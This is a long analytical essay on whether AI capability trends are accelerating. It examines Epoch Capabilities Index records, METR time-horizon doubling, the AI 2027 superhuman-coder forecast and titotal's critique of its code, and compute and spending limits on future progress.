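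Todd's revenue figures show how a total can accelerate when none of its parts do. Revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in early 2026. Over a longer period, OpenAI had grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company grows 3.5-fold a year and another, initially a tenth of its size, grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although each company's growth rate stays constant.

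The ECI record has a similar weakness, because it follows whichever company is ahead. If a company with a steeper line overtakes the leader, the record bends upwards even if no company has sped up. Todd noted that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and might only have been catching up.

He suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases beat the trend. GPT-5.5 Pro, in April, was 1.6 points above the trend line Epoch AI later fitted, and Claude Fable 5, in June, was 0.5 above. No model set a record in the following two months. By 13 August the trend line had reached 164.5, while the best score was still 162.5. A second acceleration had little support at that point.

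The results since September are harder to dismiss. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee gave OpenAI's new model a score of 166, close to the projected trend. In software engineering alone, it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The projected trend for that date was 167.9, and the upper end of its 90% prediction interval was about 174. At 14 points a year, the trend would not reach 174 until April 2027.

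The comparison is slightly imperfect because the scoring method changed at about the same time. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a method that gives better-justified ranges and allows direct comparisons between models. Bogaart and colleagues report that the new method changed scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. But they put Astra at 169, which is 3 points above Lee's figure, and the difference could reflect the new method, new benchmark results or both.

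With Astra (169) and Fable 5.2 (174) added to the 13 earlier records, the pace rises by about 6.6 points per year each year (standard error 1.7). Subtracting 3 points from both, in case the new scoring explains Astra's rise, reduces this to 3.4 (standard error 1.5). Either way, chance would not easily produce a bend this large, but it depends heavily on Fable 5.2, which Bogaart and colleagues call "just one data point".

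A bend also doesn't show that the acceleration will continue, because another trend break in mid-2026 would look much the same so far. If Fable 5.2 only brought gains forward, the record should stay near 174 until about April 2027, much as it stayed near GPT-4's score in 2023. If the pace has doubled, new records should arrive well before then, and simulations by Ho and colleagues suggest the change would show within a few months.

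In November, OpenAI published perplexity figures that may explain a new break. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI measured it after pretraining, the first stage of training, and before any training to reason. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. They then improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

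If the figures are right, OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came mostly from training after pretraining and from reasoning, and pretraining has now started to contribute again. This counts against Ge and colleagues' model, in which the base language model's ability passed its turning point in November 2024. thezvi reads the figures as further evidence of acceleration, but Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen text to test on.

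### The UK's cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimates a time horizon for cybersecurity tasks. Its estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7 months, and new models then exceeded the faster trend too. Continuing acceleration could produce this pattern, but so could a single trend break if the fitted line includes models from before the break.

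Suppose a horizon doubled every 8 months for two years and then switched permanently to doubling every 4 months. If new models came out at a steady rate, a straight line fitted to the whole record would give a doubling time of 7.2 months half a year after the switch, 6.4 after a year and 5.3 after two years. The estimate keeps falling because the old data make up a shrinking share of the record. The newest models always lie above the fitted line, even though the true doubling time hasn't changed since the switch.

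If the trend broke only once, the estimated doubling time should settle near its new value, and a line fitted only to recent models should give that value almost at once. If doublings are still getting shorter, even a line fitted only to recent models will keep underestimating the newest ones.

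## AI 2027's accelerating curve and its critics

Epoch AI's comparison could not distinguish a trend break from a mild acceleration, and forecasters in early 2025 had even less data. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, still had to choose a curve for *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025. In the scenario, an AI company automates its coding early in 2027, and within about a year its systems are much better than the best people at every cognitive task.

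Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explain the reasoning behind the date in *Timelines Forecast*, where they forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that does an AI company's coding work far faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. By their definition, the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 agents for every research engineer it employs, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

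AI 2027 uses two methods to forecast when a superhuman coder will arrive. One extends the trend in METR's time horizons to the length that a superhuman coder would need. The other estimates when AI will master RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to close the remaining gaps with real work. Lifland trusted the second method more, but the first depends much more on the shape of the curve.

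### From 15 minutes to ten years

Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They expected the first doubling to take 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, a compromise between METR's seven-month doubling time since 2019 and the faster doubling since 2024.

The forecasters disagreed widely about the time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half of work, while Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought an AI able to do six-month tasks could automate large coding projects if the task lengths were based on how long the best engineers take. He raised the figure to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and the people whose times set the task lengths were less expert and knew the code less well.

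Lifland assigned a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential and 10% to subexponential. Jurkovic assigned 50%, 40% and 10%. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in the subexponential case, 10% more. The table applies these rules to their central values, counting from April 2025.

| Curve | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 years (Lifland) | Infinite horizon |
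|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 45 months (January 2029) | 73 months (May 2031) | never |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 months (September 2027) | 37 months (May 2028) | 45 months (January 2029) |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 71 months (March 2031) | 168 months (April 2039) | never |

Lifland's required horizon is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. That difference adds 28 months to the forecast if the doubling time is constant, but less than eight months on the accelerating curve. Anyone who accepts the accelerating curve can therefore be very unsure what a superhuman coder must be able to do and still predict its arrival date fairly precisely.

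The forecasters added about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one month because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release. Lifland's published median, August 2027, is still earlier than any date in his column because of uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up research. In Lifland's version, uplift rose from about 1.1 in 2025 to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. The model applied it to only half of AI progress, because the other half came from more computing power.

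By a rough calculation, uplift shortened the constant-doubling case from 73 months to 38 and the accelerating case from 37 months to 19, so it moved the date about as much as the 10% rule did. It also made the "exponential" case superexponential in calendar time, which readers could easily miss.

After allowing for influences outside the model, both forecasters gave later medians, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2030 for Lifland. According to Schwarz in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, the forecasting company FutureSearch, which was part of the same project, put the median at 2033. Its forecasters thought the gap between benchmarks and real work was larger than Lifland and Jurkovic did. For example, they estimated that AI would need 18 months to learn to work without ready-made tests and feedback, compared with Lifland's six and Jurkovic's three.

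### Why the horizon might accelerate by itself

The 10% rule describes acceleration that would happen even if AI gave researchers no help. In April 2025, part of the support for the rule was the faster growth in METR's data since 2024. But the forecast uses this evidence twice, because the same speed-up had already shortened the first doubling from seven months to 4.5. A trend break in 2024 would justify the shorter first doubling, but not the continued shortening of later ones.

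A better argument for superexponential growth starts with a hypothetical AI that can do every task people can do, more reliably than they can. Its success rate would be high at every task length, so its time horizon would be infinite. If such an AI arrives at a finite date, the horizon must at some point outgrow every exponential.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview with the researcher Daniel Filan, Lifland said he expects the time horizon to pull away from its old trend gradually before it becomes infinite. As AI systems get better at long tasks, the S-shaped curve of success against task length should flatten. He thought the flattening might not have begun yet. METR's fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 was unusually shallow, but the shortage of hard tasks could explain that.

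Lifland also argues that an AI needs many separate pieces of knowledge to move from one-minute to five-minute tasks, but few new skills to move from hundred-year to 500-year projects. An AI that can finish a hundred-year project must already be good at planning, dividing up work and correcting its own mistakes. These skills help at many steps of the same project, so a small improvement in them could lengthen the horizon a lot.

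*AI 2027* suggested that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. Each step contains between five and six doublings, so the 10% rule makes the second about 1.7 times as quick as the first, which is roughly consistent with that estimate. But the blogger and computational physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, doubted that the comparison holds for language models. An amateur can often do a week-long job by following tutorials and copying code, while a year-long job takes experience. Language models learn from huge numbers of examples, and there are far fewer examples of long projects. Lifland and Jurkovic had conceded that doublings might not get easier if each new horizon required a lot of training on tasks of that length.

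### Whether an infinite horizon means anything

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic themselves had some doubts about the infinite-horizon argument. A footnote in their forecast noted that METR scores AI systems on their own success rates, not on whether they beat people. If those rates keep falling as tasks get longer, as people's do, they will eventually drop below 80%, and the horizon will be finite.

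Lifland later became more confident, partly because of a thought experiment about programmers who work 100 times faster than normal. Suppose that an ordinary programmer has a chance p of finishing a task in the allotted time. A sped-up one can try 100 times. If the attempts are independent and the programmer can tell which one worked, the chance of success is

1 − (1 − p)^100,

which is above 80% whenever p is above about 1.6%. Such a programmer could have an infinite 80% horizon even if ordinary people nearly always failed at very long tasks.

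The argument depends heavily on these two conditions. Repeated attempts by the same programmer often fail for the same reason, and in open-ended work, such as designing evaluations for AI systems, it can be hard to tell which attempt succeeded. The argument is much stronger for long coding projects with thorough tests than for choosing what to build.

Filan raised a different problem with the measure, which is that METR takes task lengths only from people who succeeded. If only one person in 10,000 can do a task, and that person needs an hour, it counts as a one-hour task. An AI that succeeds on such tasks 30% of the time has a 50% horizon below one hour, even though it does far better than people in general. Lifland agreed that this is unintuitive and prefers to define a task's length as the time a typical person in the job would need if they always finished eventually.

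titotal objected that an infinite horizon, taken literally, would require an AI to do tasks that take a person forever. Lifland and his colleagues replied that critics were thinking of the horizon as a measure of difficulty, while they meant it relative to people. An AI can have an infinite horizon in their sense and still fail at many problems, as long as people would fail at them too.

This answers the objection, but it also means that an infinite horizon implies less. The horizon becomes infinite when the AI passes the people it is measured against, so it could rise sharply while the AI's underlying ability improves steadily. The forecasters expected the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise in a straight line against the logarithm of effective compute, although automated AI research could make it speed up in calendar time. The acceleration they forecast therefore comes partly from measuring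 AI in hours of human work. It could still matter for predicting when AI will replace programmers, because that milestone is also defined relative to people.

Even if the infinite-horizon argument is right, it doesn't determine when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. Filan asked whether someone with other intuitions could just as legitimately put the infinite horizon in 2045, and Lifland said that this dependence on intuition was unavoidable for now. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an infinite horizon in 2045 requires each doubling to take about 1.9% less time than the last. That curve reaches Lifland's ten-year horizon in August 2030, only about ten months before a curve with a constant doubling time. It is consistent with the infinite-horizon argument but close to an exponential over the range that matters.

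Starting the acceleration later has a similar effect. Lifland suspects, based on his programming experience, that strong acceleration would begin at horizons of weeks to months. If the doubling time stays at 4.5 months until the horizon reaches one month of work, and then shrinks by 10% per doubling, the horizon reaches ten years in September 2030 instead of May 2028. He told Filan that the original choice of 10% was crude and had just seemed "roughly reasonable".

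### A curve that hardly depends on its starting point

titotal's critique, published in June 2025, went through the forecast's code as well as its arguments. The forecasters had described their accelerating curve only in words, so titotal derived the formula. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and each doubling 10% shorter, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H0 × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58),

where H0 is the starting horizon. The bracket reaches zero after 45 months, whatever H0 is, and the horizon becomes infinite. titotal entered a date in 2030 and got a complex number.

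The same thing happens, less visibly, at finite horizons. Completing n doublings takes 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months, so once n is large, further doublings add almost no time. The table shows the time needed to reach a ten-year horizon from three starting points, with the same first doubling time in each row.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
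| 15 milliseconds | 32 | 145 months | 43 months |
| 15 minutes | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 4 hours | 12 | 55 months | 33 months |

The starting horizons in the top and bottom rows differ almost a millionfold, but their dates on the accelerating curve differ by only 11 months. When a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds in the full model, which mixes all three kinds of growth, the median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

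Lifland initially defended the model because the median had moved by years, but he later agreed that its behaviour at very low starting horizons was unreasonable. The forecasters' considered answer was that nobody should change only the starting horizon. If the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI is, a much weaker AI should also have a much longer first doubling. With a 15-millisecond start, the first doubling would have to take about two years for the doubling time to fall to 4.5 months by the time the horizon reaches 15 minutes. The horizon would then become infinite about 16 years later than in the published model.

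This fix is reasonable, so titotal's point does not rule out acceleration. But the published model allowed the nonsensical combination, and the fix shows how much the accelerating case depends on the first doubling time. Under the 10% rule, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times that long, so the forecasters' range of 2.5 to 9 months puts the date anywhere between May 2027 and October 2032. METR's time-horizon data could not narrow the recent doubling time much further, and the first version of the model did not include any uncertainty in the 10%.

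### The fit to past data

A forecaster can also test a model by running it backwards and comparing the result with past data. When titotal did this with Jurkovic's central values, the accelerating curve fitted METR's earlier measurements badly. The constant-doubling case fitted better, though not especially well.

Most of the misfit came from uplift. Jurkovic thought that AI assistance had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%, and the model accordingly started with an uplift of about 1.1. But when titotal ran the formula backwards, uplift fell well below 1, which would mean AI had been slowing researchers down a few years earlier. By titotal's calculation, the model implied that progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, far more than Jurkovic had estimated.

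This turned out to be a programming mistake. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the gain from AI (the uplift minus 1), so that it would shrink towards zero in earlier years, but the code interpolated the whole uplift. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the intended method gives an uplift of 1.87, while the code gave 3.06. Because the uplift applied to half of all progress, AI progress at that point ran at twice the 2024 pace instead of the intended 1.4 times.

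With the mistake fixed, the accelerating curve matched the past much better. The forecasters admitted that this was partly luck, because they had not run the test before publishing. The match is also weak evidence for acceleration, because a constant doubling time can fit about as well. Without any uplift, the accelerating curve gives an 80% horizon of about 4 seconds for GPT-3 in mid-2020, and METR's constant seven-month doubling time gives about 3 seconds, compared with METR's figure of 2 seconds. Only a constant doubling time of 4.5 months fits badly, giving around a tenth of a second, and few people would defend that rate for the years before 2024.

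titotal made the more general point by fitting two curves, with three adjustable numbers each, to METR's eleven data points. One was the forecasters' accelerating curve, with each doubling 8.4% shorter. In the other, the exponent was a quadratic in time, so growth sped up steadily without ever becoming infinite. Both fitted about equally well. For 2030, the first gives an infinite horizon and the second gives one of a few months.

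titotal then drew six curves that a forecaster could defend with some story about which data points to ignore. An accelerating curve with each doubling 20% shorter reached both forecasters' requirements in mid-2026. METR's long-run exponential reached Jurkovic's in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035, and an S-curve with an arbitrary ceiling of ten hours never reached either. The forecasters said that they agreed with this part of the critique and liked it. It is also the part that later data have done least to weaken.

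### Where the code and the text disagreed

Besides the uplift mistake, titotal found several places where the published description did not match what the forecasters had done:

- A widely shared graph of the accelerating curve had a caption that described each doubling as 15% easier, while the model used 10%. The model had not produced the graph, which also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15.
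- In the RE-Bench method, the forecasters fitted an S-curve to past scores, but the simulation did not use the result. Each forecaster entered their own dates for when AI would master the benchmark. titotal first called the omission a falsehood, then withdrew the word because a table in the forecast did list those dates.
- A footnote argued that the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it was further evidence for acceleration. It points the other way. If two models come out 24 months apart, and companies held the first back for seven months and the second for one, they finished training 30 months apart. Progress was therefore slower than release dates suggest.

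The forecasters withdrew the footnote's argument and clarified the RE-Bench section. They also found another mistake in the graph. It applied the 15% to doublings of the logarithm of the horizon, so it showed faster growth in 2025 than they had intended. They argued that comparing new AI models with this curve had understated the support for their forecast, because the curve was above their model's typical path. That may be so, but people who took the graph for the model's prediction were still judging a curve that the model had not produced.

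### From August 2027 to November 2029

Lifland revised the model in May 2025, before titotal's critique appeared, mostly in response to suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The revision moved his median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to February 2029. Correcting the uplift mistake moved the median to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

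| Change to the model | Effect on Lifland's median |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | 13 months later |
| Corrected uplift formula | 9 months later |
| Acceleration may begin later | 5 months later |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later |
| Uncertainty about the 10% | 1 month later |
| Larger starting share for software | 1 month earlier |

These effects don't add up exactly to 27 months because Lifland estimated each one from separate random simulations. The original model's largest errors were in how AI speeds up research, not in the accelerating curve that had attracted most of the attention. It ignored diminishing returns and assumed that if AI doubled researchers' speed, software would improve twice as fast.

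The May revision also replaced the fixed 45% with a schedule. A quarter of the simulations accelerated from the start, and others began to accelerate only once the horizon had grown, so that about 90% eventually would. titotal saw no justification for a curve that is exponential for a while and then accelerates. Lifland replied that the case for acceleration is much stronger at long horizons, where the next doubling depends mostly on planning and error correction. The schedule follows from his argument about skills better than the original rule did, but it is still unclear why doubling times should then shrink by any particular percentage.

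The forecasters still defend the accelerating curve, and in late 2025 they wrote that they should have given it more than 45% probability. They agree that their evidence is much weaker than a physicist would want, but they think an explicit model is better than intuition alone. They give the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, who has to assume something about when advanced AI will arrive even if they refuse to put a number on it. titotal advised making plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters agree, but they think those plans must also hold up if advanced AI arrives early.

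By his interview with Filan, Lifland put about 90% probability on acceleration, with wide uncertainty about its strength. This figure applies to the newer AI Futures Model, which measures doublings against effective compute instead of calendar time. He had nonetheless become less confident in the 2027 date, largely because AI provides much less uplift in the newer model before it automates coding.

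METR's later measurements allow a partial check on the original forecast. Without uplift, and counting from publication, the accelerating curve predicted an 80% horizon of about 81 minutes when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A constant doubling time of 4.5 months predicted about 72 minutes, and METR's long-run doubling time of seven months predicted 41. METR's estimate was about 70. The initial 4.5-month doubling time was therefore a good guess, but the two curves that share it are too close together to distinguish with an estimate this noisy. With the published uplift, the accelerating curve predicts roughly 140 minutes, which looks too high, but METR's error bars are too wide to be sure.

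The accelerating and constant curves do not differ by a factor of two until about November 2026, when they give 80% horizons of roughly nine and five hours. If 50% horizons are still about five times as long, they would be well above 16 hours on both curves, the level at which METR considers its earlier task set unreliable.

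## Compute and spending: how inputs set the pace of doublings

In AI 2027's model, half of AI progress came from growing computing power. That half depends mostly on how much companies spend, so a change in spending could shorten or lengthen doubling times even if AI didn't help researchers.

### How growing inputs can give a constant doubling time

Suppose that the time horizon H follows a power law in effective compute,

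H = k × (A × C)^γ,

where C is training compute, A is the multiplier from better algorithms, and k and γ are constants. Every doubling of A × C multiplies H by 2^γ. If γ is below 1, returns diminish, and companies have to more than double effective compute to double the horizon. The horizon still doubles at regular intervals as long as effective compute does. Its doubling time is the doubling time of effective compute divided by γ.

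The doubling time can stay constant while progress gets steadily more expensive. It shrinks only if γ or the growth rate of inputs rises. If spending triples every year and γ stays the same, each year's budget is a record but the doubling time doesn't change.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, gives these growth rates:

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5x |
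| Cost of training them | 3.5x |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49x |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x |

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 4x to 6x a year (90% interval). *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, gives a lower figure of about 3.55x a year, based on a comparison of the chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with those planned for an OpenAI site in 2026. For algorithms, the usual estimate is 3x a year, which Genewein and colleagues use.

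Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending. Training costs rise 3.5x a year and chips improve 1.49x a year, which together imply compute growth of 5.2x a year, close to the 5x that Epoch AI measures. Some of the money paid for longer training runs, whose duration has grown by about 1.4x a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and Epoch AI expects leading developers to reach that limit around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, compute growth would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x, unless companies added chips faster to compensate.

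### What happens when compute grows more slowly

For example, with round numbers, if training compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, effective compute doubles about 3.6 times a year (2 doublings from compute and 1.58 from algorithms). If the time horizon doubles every four months, or three times a year, each horizon doubling takes about 1.2 doublings of effective compute.

If compute growth falls to 1.5x a year and algorithms keep improving 3x a year, effective compute doubles 2.17 times a year. At 1.2 doublings of effective compute per horizon doubling, the horizon doubles about 1.8 times a year, or once every 6.6 months.

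Algorithms probably wouldn't keep improving at the same rate, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. The table shows the horizon's doubling time, in months, under three assumptions about what algorithmic progress depends on. The middle column is based on estimates for OpenAI in the paper discussed below and on the assumption that staff numbers keep growing 1.6x a year.

| Growth of compute per year | Algorithms unaffected | Algorithms need compute and staff | Algorithms need only compute |
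|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3x | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 2.5x | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| 1.5x | 6.6 | 10.2 | 13.7 |

The three assumptions lead to similar results for a mild slowdown, but the results differ by a factor of two for a severe one. That difference is about as large as the effect of the 10% rule in AI 2027 over several doublings.

If spending stopped rising, growth in computing power would slow over some years to roughly 1.5x a year, because chips would still improve by about that much. If chip purchases have been growing 2.5x a year and spending then stays level, the total stock of computing power still grows by about 1.9x in the first year and 1.7x in the second, ignoring chips that wear out. Doubling times would therefore lengthen gradually until compute growth settled near 1.5x.

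### A forecast built on OpenAI's own spending plans

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out the right-hand column's assumption in full. Their model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon a function of A × C, as above. The second is Jones's research equation, with the computing power used for experiments, E, in place of the number of researchers:

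dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ.

A positive β means that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If E grows at a constant rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Experimental and training compute are both part of a company's research budget, and the paper assumes that they grow in step. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to the growth rate of total research compute, so if compute grows at half the rate, the horizon does too.

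Whitfill and colleagues tested whether the horizon follows a power law in training compute by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same algorithms, so their differences come mostly from compute. The team measured the Llama models' horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the rest from benchmark scores. A single slope fitted 30 data points well on logarithmic axes (R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute).

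The slope of log horizon against log training compute was about 0.45, so doubling compute without changing the algorithms lengthens the horizon by about 37%, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much compute. The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it flattens somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

For future compute, they took OpenAI's own spending forecasts up to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information, and assumed that chips would keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate. Compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and more slowly after that. They compared the result with a steady seven-month doubling time:

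- An AI system with a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.
- A one-month horizon at an 80% success rate arrives seven years later than the steady trend implies.
- If returns to compute really do flatten as the largest models suggest, even a one-week horizon at 50% arrives seven years late instead of two.

The delays get longer for harder milestones because more of the doublings needed to reach them fall in the slow period. For the same reason, the forecast is sensitive to the current doubling time. With four-month doublings from 16 hours in May 2026, the 50% horizon would reach a month of work in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown starts. A slowdown in 2028 would then delay horizons of a year or more, but not the one-month horizon. The paper's method is still current, but its dates are already somewhat outdated for this reason.

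The model's most contestable assumption is that researchers' labour doesn't limit algorithmic progress. If only compute matters, AI systems that do research can't speed up algorithmic progress, so the model excludes the feedback that AI 2027 relied on. The paper acknowledges this, and its appendix adds labour to the second equation, where it counts for about two-thirds of research input. In that version, halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%.

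That result depends on staff numbers growing slowly. If AI systems count as researchers and research labour grows tenfold a year, the same equation gives a horizon doubling time of about 4.2 months even with compute growing only 1.5x a year, so the extra labour would almost cancel the slowdown. This probably overstates the effect of labour, because AI researchers run on the same scarce chips as experiments, and ideas that need large experiments still have to be tested. But it shows how much the forecast depends on whether labour can substitute for compute in research.

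By contrast, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), presented as a rough research note, argues that there is a good chance the need for compute-heavy experiments wouldn't stop software-driven acceleration, though it accepts that this need is one of the strongest objections. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* takes a middle position. METR's researchers expected compute limits to slow the growth of horizons somewhat, with more investment in algorithms making up part of the difference.

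### Why more money might speed progress up

OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would grow about 80-fold in a year, after growing tenfold in 2025.

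Larger budgets let companies train bigger models and run more experiments. A March 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that final training runs account for a minority of spending on research compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, faster growth in experimental compute makes algorithms improve faster, so a spending boom shortens doubling times through both training compute and algorithmic progress.

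OpenAI has argued that better models bring in revenue that pays for more compute, and that "the cycle compounds". Compounding growth is usually exponential, though. If revenue rises in proportion to compute and the company always spends the same share of it on compute, compute grows at a constant rate. With that share fixed, growth would become superexponential only if each doubling of compute more than doubled revenue.

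A participant in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, described a simple way to estimate whether longer task horizons can justify rising training costs. If people's hourly wage is constant, an AI that does tasks twice as long does work worth twice as much per task, which justifies at most a doubling of costs. With seven-month doublings, horizons grow 3.3x a year, slightly less than the 3.5x growth in training costs. With four-month doublings, they grow 8x a year, much faster than training costs. The participant thought the simplification implausible, and it leaves out the cost of running the models. Still, it gives some reason to think that spending can keep growing while horizons double this fast, and that this growth would be harder to justify if the doublings slowed down.

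Spending by the four largest buyers, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, has accelerated slightly. Epoch AI put its usual growth at about 70% a year, but Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that spending passed $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier.

But some of this growth in spending is inflation. Meta raised its budget in April partly because components had become more expensive, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. A shortage of memory chips also drove up hardware costs, according to 劉's *拆解科技巨頭最新財報*, a Chinese-language review of the same results. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is a better measure for forecasting. It has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. The world total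 has grown exponentially in that period, with no sign of acceleration.

### How long spending can keep growing

The fastest-growing AI companies have expanded their compute faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, they start with 20% and their compute grows 4x a year while the world total grows 3x, so they reach about 80% within five years. If the world total grows only 2.5x a year, they reach that share in three years, around the end of 2028. Their compute growth then has to slow to the industry's rate.

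Epoch AI calculates that sustaining 4x annual growth after that point would require total spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. The argument is strong because even a very profitable AI industry would have trouble growing that fast.

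Investors have already become less patient. In October 2026, Alphabet reported that its cloud revenue had more than doubled, but its profits and revenue fell short of expectations and its shares dropped by almost 13%, according to Chittum (2026) in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over a year. According to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*, the rating agency Moody's estimated in July that six large AI spenders owed about $460 billion in direct debt and warned that their plans could hurt their credit quality.

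The companies haven't cut their plans much. Fitzgerald puts their combined guidance for 2026 at $720–740 billion, slightly below July's figure because Microsoft lowered its own by $5 billion. They had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, so the guidance leaves at most about $225 billion for the fourth quarter, hardly more than they spent in the third. Wall Street forecasts put 2027 spending above $1 trillion. Spending of $1 trillion would be an increase of about 37%, and if chips keep improving at their recent rate, new computing capacity would grow about 2x a year instead of 2.5x.

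Supply is also a constraint. Microsoft blamed its lower figure on late deliveries from outside data-centre providers, and its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. The largest data centre now has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects the largest in January 2028 to have that of 3.7 million, growth of about 2.2x a year. That is well below the 5x-a-year trend in training compute, although companies can train one model across several sites.

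Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued in 2025 that each further tenfold increase in compute takes longer to plan and build. Because returns are uncertain, investors would also rather expand in steps, checking the results before paying for the next step. Manufacturers can still exceed expectations. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom doubled the computing power of the chips it shipped for Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

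Long construction times help forecasters because much of the computing power that companies will have in 2028 depends on orders they place in 2026. A sharp fall in compute growth would probably show up in orders and construction before it affected time horizons.

### Reinforcement learning from a low base

Another argument for slowing applies even if total spending doesn't falter. With the slope of 0.45 that Whitfill and colleagues measured, compute growth of 4–5x a year and algorithmic gains of 3x a year produce a horizon doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's long-run figure. At the same slope, four-month doublings would require effective compute to grow almost a hundredfold a year. Either the slope is too low for today's models, which is quite possible because it comes from so few models, or something other than the usual inputs sped up progress after 2024.

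The most obvious candidate is reinforcement learning, which companies used to turn language models into reasoning models. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reported that early reasoning models used only 10^23 to 10^24 calculations for reinforcement learning, compared with over 10^26 for the largest complete training runs. It also said that companies were increasing the amount tenfold every three to five months.

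A stage of training that starts with little compute can grow quickly at first without adding much to the total. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as the rest of training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. The next tenfold increase raises it by 82%, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* projected that reinforcement learning would catch up with total training compute perhaps within a year, then grow at the overall rate of about 4x a year.

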